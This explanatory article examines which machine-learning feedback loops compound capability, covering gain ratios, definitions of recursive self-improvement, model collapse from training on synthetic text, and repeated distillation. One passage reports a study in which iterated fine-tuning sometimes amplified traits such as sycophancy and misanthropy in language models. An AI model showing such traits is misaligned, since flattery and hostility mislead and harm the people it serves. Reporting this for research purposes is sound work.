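# Which machine learning feedback loops compound capability, and which only look recursive

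## What it means for a loop to compound

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training sets them. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm compares it with the real next fragment and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages use smaller, more targeted material. Developers show the model good answers to imitate, or let it attempt tasks, score the attempts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

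Much of what a model learns from now comes from models themselves. Models write training examples, grade answers, play games against copies of themselves and write parts of the code that trains their successors. Each of these is a feedback loop, meaning a process whose output in one round becomes an input to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that arguably most technologies have some feedback, so feedback alone is little evidence of compounding. The more informative facts about a loop are how the second round's gain compares with the first's and where that second gain came from.

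### Generate, judge, update, repeat

Almost all of these loops have four steps. First, a model generates something, such as answers, game moves, a program or a design for a new network. Second, a verifier judges the output. The verifier may be a program that runs tests, a proof checker, the rules of a game or another model. Third, an update uses the selected outputs to change the system, through training or a code edit. Fourth, the changed system generates again.

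In one round of a feedback loop, for example, a model might write a hundred solutions to each of a thousand algebra problems. A script keeps the solutions whose final number matches the answer key, developers train the model on those, and the new model attempts the problems again. In some loops, developers skip the checking step and train the model on everything it writes.

The algebra loop's problems, answer key, computing power and base model all came from outside the loop. A loop is closed if it can keep running without any growth in its outside inputs, so a closed loop can still use a fixed answer key and a constant supply of electricity. A constant input can stay useful for a very long time. For example, the fixed rules of chess can determine the result of any number of new games.

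### The gain ratio

The gain ratio is one round's gain divided by the previous round's gain. In an example loop, the first round adds 10 points to some score, and the ratio then stays constant.

| Gain ratio | Total gain after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Gain in round 10 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 19.4 | 19.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
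| 1.2 | 10 | 36.4 | 74.4 | about 260 | 51.6 |

With a first gain *g* and a ratio *r* other than 1, the total gain after *n* rounds is *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). When *r* is below 1, the loop saturates, meaning that the gains shrink and the total approaches a ceiling of *g*/(1 − *r*), here 20 points. The loop compounds when *r* is 1 or more with outside inputs held fixed. It collapses if the gains turn negative or the outputs lose their variety over successive rounds.

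Real ratios are noisy and drift, so short experiments are hard to interpret. The bottom two rows of the table differ by only 6.4 points after three rounds, but by about 160 after ten. Shrinking gains also do not guarantee a ceiling. If each round's gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains keep shrinking but the total grows without limit. It takes about a thousand rounds to reach 75 points.

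Compounding is also a weaker property than self-sustaining acceleration, and people often run the two together. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the second term for cases where the growth *rate* rises while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Consider the ratio of 1.2 again, in a system that starts at 50 points. It goes to 60, then 72, then 86.4. The gains get bigger every time, but the growth rate is 20 per cent in every round, so this is ordinary exponential growth with no acceleration in their sense. (They state the exact threshold in elasticities, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input.)

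The ratio is measured per round, and rounds differ enormously in length. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives lengths ranging from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing process. Its author expects the very short loops to saturate quickly if nothing else changes, because they touch only a small part of what makes a system better at AI research. The paper also shows mathematically that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, capability can still grow dramatically but cannot reach infinity by any finite date (a "singularity"), however fast the gain per round grows.

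### The same progress on different scales

One problem with the gain ratio is that it depends on the units. Suppose a loop doubles a model's efficiency every round, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The gains are 1, 2 and 4, a ratio of 2. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one step, every gain is 1, so the ratio is also 1. Forethought gives chess programs as an example. Their progress has been roughly linear in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent, and those odds have grown exponentially.

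Percentages cause the most trouble because they stop at 100. If a model's success rate on some kind of task goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, the gains are 9 and 0.9 percentage points, a ratio of 0.1, which looks like severe saturation. Measured by the average number of tasks per failure, the same improvement goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, so the gains are 90 and 900 and the ratio is 10. If we use the logarithm of that number instead, the ratio is 1.

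No scale is correct in general, so a claim that a loop compounds needs a named scale, preferably one chosen before seeing the results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a reasonable candidate, measuring capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, at fixed prices and a fixed tolerance for error. On such a scale, the gain in each round is the growth rate, so a gain ratio above 1 with inputs fixed amounts to self-sustaining acceleration. Other verdicts depend less on the choice of scale, since a model that gets worse or a loop that settles at 70 per cent does so on every sensible scale.

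### Gains that come from outside the loop

Steady improvement over many rounds can have causes that have little to do with recursion. The most common is probably growth in outside inputs. Suppose a loop has a gain ratio of 0.5 on its own, but its developers double the compute and the supply of problems every round, and the gains scale in proportion. If the first round gains 10 points, every later round will too. The ratio will look like 1 to anyone who sees only those gains, but it will fall back to 0.5 in the first round in which the inputs don't double.

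Burtsev makes the same point more formally with a model based on the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI development he defines it as χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how strongly a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows across development cycles if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Money, staff and compute do not appear in the formula because, in the simplest version of the model, they speed everything up, including the rate at which research gets harder, and so leave the number unchanged. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of amplification, and Burtsev concludes that one has to estimate both the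 feedback and how fast research gets harder across successive cycles. This is a theoretical result from a minimal model, and he offers no measured value, but the logic also applies to smaller loops.

The gain may instead come from a stronger teacher. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher scores 80 and the student starts at 40, closing half the gap each round takes the student to 60, then 70, then 75. The gains shrink as the student approaches the teacher's score, and a better teacher can make them larger again. A series of such students can look like a model improving itself, when the loop is transferring capability that the teacher already had.

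Whether a loop compounds can depend on where one draws its boundary. The teacher is an outside input to the student's loop, but both belong to the AI industry, whose members learn from one another. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between laboratories can push the group over the threshold while each laboratory stays below it. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and the transfer in each direction is also 0.6, their joint reproduction number is 1.2.

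Third, the score may rise because the loop has tuned the model to the score. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a long-standing gap between a model that is more accurate on paper and a model that people find more productive. He argues that agents are already good at lowering a single number such as test loss, while the best researchers balance many measures at once. In their economic analysis, Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most economically valuable work depends on. The narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. Even a rise that doesn't come from tuning to the score may be smaller than it looks. A better score on the first attempt can mean only that the model now reliably gives answers it could already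 reach in many attempts, which is why researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* independent attempts.

Testing whether a loop compounds means holding the outside inputs fixed (the tasks, the verifier, the human data, the teacher if there is one, and the compute per round), choosing a scale, measuring on problems that played no part in the judging step, and tracking the gain ratio for as many rounds as the budget allows. As a control, the same total compute can be spent on one long training run to see whether the rounds added anything. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and even one that did would describe only the range it covered. Forethought stresses that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, a ratio above or below the threshold over some stretch can neither confirm nor rule out a later explosion.

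### What a proof can settle

Some loops are simple enough to analyze mathematically, and a proof can cover rounds that nobody has run. A full round can be treated as a function *F* that takes the current model and returns the next. For the example in the table, with the score starting at zero, the function is *F*(*s*) = 10 + *rs*, where *s* is the current score and the slope *r* is the gain ratio.

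A fixed point is a state that a round leaves unchanged. With *r* = 0.5, the fixed point is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. A proof of convergence shows that repeated rounds bring the model ever closer to such a point. With *r* = 0.5, each round halves the remaining distance, so the gains halve too. With *r* = 1 no fixed point exists, and with *r* = 1.2 the only one is −50 and the score moves away from it. A bound is a weaker result that limits how high the score can go, or how much damage can occur, but may leave open what happens within that limit.

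Convergence usually implies a ceiling, because once a model stops changing, its scores stop changing too. A convergence proof is therefore evidence that a loop is stable, but normally also evidence that it won't keep compounding. For example, self-play fine-tuning, in which a language model trains against its own previous version, provably converges to the distribution of its training data, so the human examples set the limit.

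How much a ceiling limits a loop depends on where it lies. The fixed point of a game-playing loop might be perfect play, far above any human, while that of a collapsing loop might be a model that produces the same sentence forever. Proofs also rest on assumptions, such as unlimited samples or an update step that always finds the best weights, and they cover a fixed function *F*, which changes with new data or a new architecture. Burtsev shows that in a research paradigm with a finite frontier, amplification must end before the frontier, because progress there becomes indefinitely hard while the feedback stays finite. He also notes that a scientific advance can move the frontier.

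### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Most public argument about these loops uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), but people often mean different things by it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, categorised these meanings in a short research note.

The loosest definition counts any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. METR attributes this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong. Forethought deliberately adopts it, including cases where humans do nearly all the work or where the gains quickly fizzle out. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, gives a nearly as broad definition, in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised version from then on.

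Lambert sets a much stricter standard. The loop must be closed, each model must yield bigger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction breaks all three conditions in practice, so he proposes a "lossy" alternative in which progress is closer to linear.

The third sense of recursive self-improvement is full automation. In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and add that "we are not there yet". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of quotations, records Clark distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories.

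In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen traces an older, narrower usage of the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 used it to mean a single system rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Lermen argues that current models have no special insight into their own workings, so AI that does AI research by curating data and tuning parameters doesn't fit this meaning and has slower feedback.

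A loop can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. Loose feedback already exists. Research could be fully automated with a gain ratio below 1, if it gets harder faster than the automated researchers improve. The mathematician I. J. Good missed this in 1965 when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection explicitly. Capability can also compound while humans remain involved. The evidence so far supports the weaker meanings. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

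*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a different survey with the same main title, gives the best overview of what researchers are building. It sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by how far the loop is closed, meaning who checks the result. The systems improve their behaviour while in use (393 papers), their weights through a training phase (340), the evaluator that defines "better" (318) or the research process itself (139). Another 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. A person may review every change, audit the outcomes of an automatic signal, or be absent altogether, and nearly all the papers fall in the middle group. A loop with no human reviewer can still consume more compute every round, so it isn't necessarily closed in the sense defined earlier.

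The counts are approximate because a single annotator corrected an automatic classification, and companies' most advanced work is visible only where they publish it. Across all four categories, demonstrated improvement is strongest where the verifier is a proof checker, weaker with tests and benchmarks, weaker still with a model as judge, and weakest where a model relies on its own confidence. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative observation rather than a measured law. The most direct evidence they cite for the bottom of that ranking is the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside check. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, but a single verification step in the third round was enough to make the revisions progress again. The models only rewrote text and were not trained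 between rounds, so the result bears on training loops only by analogy.

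## Training on a model's own unchecked text

The simplest feedback loop has no verifier. A model writes text, developers train a new model on all of it, and the new model writes the text for the next round. If developers could sample unlimited text and fit the new model to it perfectly, the new model would be an exact copy of the old one, because nothing predicts a model's output better than the model itself. So even in the ideal case, a round produces no improvement. In practice, samples are finite and training is imperfect, so repeating the loop usually makes the model worse or less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

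### How rare events disappear

Suppose one in every 1,000 texts a model writes mentions an obscure village, and developers sample 1,000 of its texts to train a new model. Each text has a 0.999 chance of leaving the village out, so the chance that all 1,000 leave it out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens and the new model copies the frequencies in its training data, it will never mention the village, and neither will any successors trained the same way.

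In the other 63 per cent of cases the village appears at least once, and if it appears several times it becomes more common in the next model. Its frequency stays the same on average, but once it falls to zero it stays there. The village is gone from about 73 per cent of such chains after five rounds and from about 84 per cent after ten. Real language models lose rare events less abruptly, because they give every possible text at least a tiny probability.

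The spread of continuous data shrinks in a similar way. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian (a bell curve), fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 numbers from that, and so on. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, measures the spread around the sample's own average, which always lies a little closer to the sample than the true average does. Each new Gaussian therefore has, on average, 99/100 of the variance of the one before. After 100 rounds, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, again about 37 per cent.

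A well-known correction removes this bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, with a fixed sample size, the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. A few chains with very large variance keep the average from falling while the typical chain's variance shrinks. With 100 samples per round, a typical corrected chain has about 36 per cent of its variance left after 100 rounds, and a typical uncorrected one has about 13 per cent.

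The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many rounds, so it doesn't establish how quickly the variance shrinks. With a million samples per round instead of 100, a hundred rounds of uncorrected fitting would reduce the variance by about 0.01 per cent on average. But finite sampling is only one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues list, and more samples don't remove the other two. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when one bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

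### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (word fragments), and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations. They ran the chain five times with different random seeds.

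"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With none of the original data kept, average perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the rounds. When a random 10 per cent of the original data was mixed into every round, and training ran for longer, the model got only slightly worse. In the paper's best-known example, from the run without original data, the ninth-round model was given a passage about medieval church towers and continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

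The effect is real but modest compared with the untuned model's perplexity of 115. The design also favoured collapse, because the researchers generated text by beam search. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it removed rare text beyond what was lost by chance.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) suggests that some of the fastest reported collapses were caused by a fixed random seed in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. To choose each token, vLLM draws a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and picks the entry whose probability is largest relative to its number. If the user sets one fixed seed, vLLM reuses the same numbers for every text in the batch, and again in the next round. Training raises the probability of the chosen tokens, so the same numbers then select them by a wider margin. Under a fixed seed, the share of four-word sequences that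 were distinct in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. With a separate seed for each text, it stayed above 0.99.

This doesn't fully explain collapse, because even with separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three rounds although their wording stayed varied. Liu and Han also found the same seeding pattern in one published collapse experiment, by Kazdan and colleagues, but didn't establish how much of its result the pattern explains.

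### Replacing data or adding to it

In the chains above, each round's text replaces most or all of the previous data, which developers rarely do in practice. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which the original data and every later batch of synthetic data stay in the training set.

The researchers first trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. A GPT-2-style model with 9 million weights had a perplexity of about 6 when trained on the original stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, perplexity rose to 18 by the tenth model. When the output was added to the previous data instead, perplexity fell slightly, to 5.7 by the fourth model. The accumulating models also trained on more data for more steps in every round, which may account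 for that small gain. Enlarging the purely synthetic training sets to the same size did not prevent the decline, and perplexity still reached about 9 by the fourth model.

Accumulation worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with a model that generates human faces, the error still rose slowly over the rounds, and details such as glasses stopped appearing.

Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* input features. Each round has *T* examples, and each example's label contains random noise with variance σ². The first model fits some of this noise by accident, and the expected error this causes is

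*E*₁ = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

That model then labels the inputs for the next round, and the process adds fresh noise to its labels. If the new labels replace the old ones, the earlier errors remain and each fit adds another of the same size, so the *n*th model's error is *n* × *E*₁. If the data accumulate, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted weights 1/*i* as much as the first batch's noise did, and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is *E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds *E*₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 *E*₁.

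| Model in the chain | Error if data are replaced | Error if data are all synthetic but growing | Error if real and synthetic data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

(All errors are multiples of *E*₁.)

Even with this bound, the loop never improves on its first model, and its error ends up 64 per cent higher. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites earlier findings that a model trained on accumulated data does worse than one trained only on real data.

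The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model has no systematic bias to pass on, and that each round's noise is independent of the previous round's. It also assumes that developers keep all the data, so the training set grows every round. A fixed budget would rule out that growth, and *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) argues that drawing a fixed-size subset from the accumulated data is closer to what developers do. The paper also cites later theoretical work that extends the π²/6 bound well beyond linear regression.

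### When a small synthetic share does damage

A result that seems to contradict all this comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They showed that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause collapse. They too studied linear regression, but on a mixture in which a fraction *p* of the *n* examples is synthetic. In the simplest case, with many more examples than features, the error is approximately

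σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not if the mixture stays the same. Here *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels differs from the true one.

"Collapse" in this paper means that more data stops helping, not that the model breaks down. With 1 per cent synthetic data, the error floor is *c*²/10,000. If σ² and *c*² both equal 1, the floor matters only once there are around 10,000 examples per feature. With 50 per cent synthetic data, the floor is *c*²/4 and, for the same values, starts to matter at about four examples per feature.

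The two papers' conclusions sound contradictory because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues hold the amount of real data fixed and ask whether error grows without limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues let the whole dataset grow, including the real data, and ask whether error keeps falling as it would with real data alone. In a chain of models whose error settles at 1.64 times its first value, error stays bounded but does not keep falling.

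The key assumption behind the floor is that the synthetic data have a fixed bias. If the generator gets closer to the truth as it trains on more real data, *c*² shrinks and the floor drops. A verifier that removes wrong examples could have a similar effect. Dohmatob and colleagues also tested models their theory doesn't cover. In small image classifiers, the benefit of more data leveled off. In a small GPT-2 trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement, and the researchers only expect a plateau to follow. *A Tale of Tails* (2024), a companion paper by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, similarly treats collapse as a change in how performance scales with data, which can include the loss of particular skills.

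How much human data a loop needs to avoid collapse is still an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed proportions are not enough and that sufficient human data does prevent collapse, but that the exact dynamics between these two cases remain hard to characterise.

### Tests on larger models

Most of these experiments used toy models, and a capable model might do better. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models with published training data. In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

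After three rounds, every version was worse. The 7B model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the length of the prompt, and the 13B model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training data also rose in every case. The benchmark averages fell by a few tenths of a point per round, a much slower decline than in the jackrabbit example.

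Another experiment, run for one round on the 7B model only, filtered the text by how predictable it was to the model. Keeping the middle third matched the starting average of 59.9, but perplexity still worsened, so the filter limited the damage but did not improve the model.

A control run suggests that the synthetic text caused the damage. With the same training settings and a billion tokens of real text, the 7B model improved to between 60.6 and 66.3, depending on the corpus. The 13B model stayed at around 65, compared with 64.5 after one round of training on synthetic text. The diversity of the synthetic text did not predict the damage, but its quality may have. When GPT-4o compared texts from the unprompted 7B model with real training documents, it preferred the synthetic text 11 per cent of the time in the first round and 1 per cent in the third.

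Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiments show only that the loop fails without such a pipeline. I think the inference is plausible, but it needs evidence from loops that have one.

The loop might also strengthen something other than capability, such as a harmful tendency. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious belief in luck. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that model's output, and repeated the process. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, and they found this was mostly the case. With enough training examples, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds without growing stronger,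 though with fewer examples it often faded.

Traits grew in only 12 of the 270 trials in which models wrote free-form documents. A trait counted as growing if its score was at least 15 points out of 100 above its starting level in the fourth round or later. Growth was also fragile. In one chat experiment, the luck trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples but almost vanished when it trained on 26. Stronger traits usually came with less coherent text, and one model with the luck trait ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

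The main exception was direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour one response over another. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's responses as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and carried the updated weights into each new round. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when the researchers restarted each round from the original weights. The preference labels push every round away from the original model, in effect acting as a verifier that rewards the trait, so this loop isn't quite unchecked.

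### Writing new text from real documents

The models in the loops described so far had almost no new information to learn from, but other models' text can supply some. Vu and colleagues found that models training on each other's output can pick up knowledge that originally came from real data only one developer holds, though they also become more alike on the tasks they share.

Developers can also give a model real documents and ask it to rewrite them as encyclopedia articles, tutorials or questions and answers. The facts come from the documents, and the model presents them in new ways. A student model soon stops benefiting from word-for-word repeats of a document, but varied versions let it keep learning from the same facts for longer.

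Training on rewritten documents can help even when the model rewrites them itself. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents from a reading-comprehension test. The original documents improved its accuracy by at most 3.5 per cent. Its own rewritten versions improved it by 16.6 per cent, and accuracy was still rising after hundreds of versions of each document. A stronger teacher can't explain the gain, because the same model wrote the versions and trained on them. But each further gain required multiplying the number of versions, and the method helped far less with other material. On anatomy questions, rewritten textbooks added only 3.0 per cent, while letting the model look up passages added 12.6 per cent.

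*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real data synthetic text can save. A small student model was trained on 200 million tokens of web text plus versions rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 versions per document, the student did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and further versions seemed unlikely to add much. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting written reasoning between them raised the figure to 1.80. Llama was unchanged, so this improvement came from a better method, which people devised. Llama was also much larger than the student, so some of the benefit may be distillation, although Kim, Kotha and colleagues argue that this is not the whole explanation.

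### Why the loop does not close

A model can improve by training on documents it has rewritten. For the loop to compound, the improved model must also write better training text than its predecessor, and the next student model must benefit from that better text. Several groups have tested this by training the same student model on text from different writer models.

Kotha and colleagues found that replacing a 3B writer with an 8B one improved an 8B student by 3.8 per cent, but moving to a 70B writer added only 1.2 per cent. They also trained a writer on the documents it was about to rewrite, which is close to what a second round would do, but this did not make its text more useful.

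*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which generated over a trillion tokens in all. In one set of experiments, Gemma 3 models of five sizes turned web pages into mathematics problems with worked solutions. Student models of four sizes then trained on equal parts of these problems and real web text. The table gives each student's average benchmark score.

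| Writer size | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Increasing the writer's size from 270M to 1B helps every student. Larger writers show no clear trend beyond that, even though the 27B writer is far more capable. Scores in the 2.9B column rise and fall by more than a point, so small differences probably mean little.

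Two other studies broadly agree. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that text from an 8B Llama model was better training data than text from a 3B one, but that text from a 70B model was no better than the 8B model's and sometimes worse. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), text from a 3B model improved results by 3.3 percentage points over ordinary web data, and text from an 8B model improved them by 3.7.

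The likely reason is that rewriting is easy. The document already contains the information, so once a model can rewrite it competently, extra ability adds little. *BeyondWeb* contrasts this with synthetic text written from scratch, where the model must supply the knowledge itself and its size matters a great deal.

Suppose the first round improves a model by 10 points, but every 10-point improvement in the writer improves the student by only 1 point. With this gain ratio of 0.1, the second round adds 1 point, the third adds 0.1, and the total gain levels off at about 11.1 points. If a better writer doesn't improve the student, the ratio is zero, and a second round achieves nothing that the original model couldn't have achieved by writing more versions in the first.

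None of these studies ran the full loop for several rounds, and a bigger model is only a stand-in for an improved one. The answer may also depend on the task. When Niklaus and colleagues used a harder prompt, which asks the writer to reason about a document and plan before rewriting it, a 4B writer scored 14.58 and a 1B writer scored 13.72. On harder writing tasks, improving the writer may therefore keep helping for longer, but nobody has yet shown a task where it helps round after round.

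## Repeated distillation

Developers mostly use distillation to make small, cheap student models that behave like their large teachers. It becomes a feedback loop when the student then teaches another student. How much the loop can gain depends mainly on whether the teacher is stronger than the student, identical to it or weaker.

### What the student learns to match

In ordinary training, a language model gets credit only for the probability it gave to the token that really came next. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole list of probabilities. The loss for one prediction is

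−Σ *p*ₜ(*a*) log *p*ₛ(*a*),

summed over every token *a* in the vocabulary, where *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. For a given teacher, it is lowest when the two lists are the same.

Suppose that after some phrase people write "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. One human sentence shows the student only one of the two words, and the student would need about a hundred such sentences to estimate the split to within five points. A good teacher supplies the split immediately. For a photo of a husky, a teacher's output might be 90 per cent dog, 9 per cent wolf and almost nothing for lorry. These probabilities carry information about what huskies look like. Researchers call the information in the wrong answers "dark knowledge".

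Dark knowledge explains only part of the benefit. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on the outputs of classifiers of the same design. This reduced the average error of four networks on a 100-category test from 17.5 to 16.5 per cent. When they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong answers, the error still fell to 17.1 per cent, so almost 40 per cent of the benefit didn't depend on which wrong answers resembled the right one. Training on only the true labels, but giving more weight to images on which the teacher was confident, reduced the error to 17.4 per cent.

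Many developers can see only the text a teacher model generates, not the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens. Each token in that text is a single sample from those probabilities, so the student needs more examples to learn the same thing.

### A stronger teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of distillation for language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, with many pairings of teacher and student, and fitted a formula to estimate how well a student will predict real text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's performance only through how well the teacher itself predicted text.

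A better teacher helps at first, but beyond some point it makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, the student's probabilities differ increasingly from the teacher's, and eventually this mismatch outweighs the benefit of a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the turning point depends on how well the teacher and the student each learn from ordinary data, not just on their sizes. A larger student can use a better teacher, so the students must become more capable for a chain of improving teachers to keep helping.

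Distillation also doesn't raise the best performance a student can reach. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matched or beat distillation. When the compute used to train the teacher was counted too, the best student was always worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the whole compute budget. Distillation saves compute when a teacher already exists or has other uses. These results are for predicting web text and may not apply to skills such as long mathematical reasoning, for which good human examples are scarce.

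In 2026 there was a public dispute over how much of Chinese models' rapid progress came from distilling stronger American models. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). Neither account gives a way to separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research, data and compute. To the extent that the official is right, the rapid progress is catch-up, and it should slow as the Chinese models approach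 the American ones.

### A model teaching a copy of itself

In self-distillation, a model is trained on labels predicted by an earlier model of the same design instead of a stronger teacher. Its own predictions then become the labels for the next model. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) worked out the effect of this process in kernel ridge regression, a method that fits a curve to data while penalising complicated curves.

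The labels can be split into components, which are patterns of different complexity. Each has a strength *d*, which is high for patterns that the method fits easily. One fit multiplies a component by

*d*/(*c* + *d*),

where *c* is the size of the penalty. With *c* = 1, a component with *d* = 9 keeps 0.9 of its size and one with *d* = 1 keeps 0.5. The next round fits the shrunken labels and multiplies by the same factors again. After five rounds, 0.9⁵ or 59 per cent of the first component remains, but only 0.5⁵ or 3 per cent of the second.

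Repeated distillation helps if the component that shrinks quickly is mostly noise. Suppose the labels contain a true signal of size 10 in the first component and noise of size 6 in the second. The error is the square of the lost signal plus the square of the remaining noise.

| Rounds (including the first fit) | Signal left | Noise left | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 36 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
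| 2 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.75 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.006 | 42.4 |

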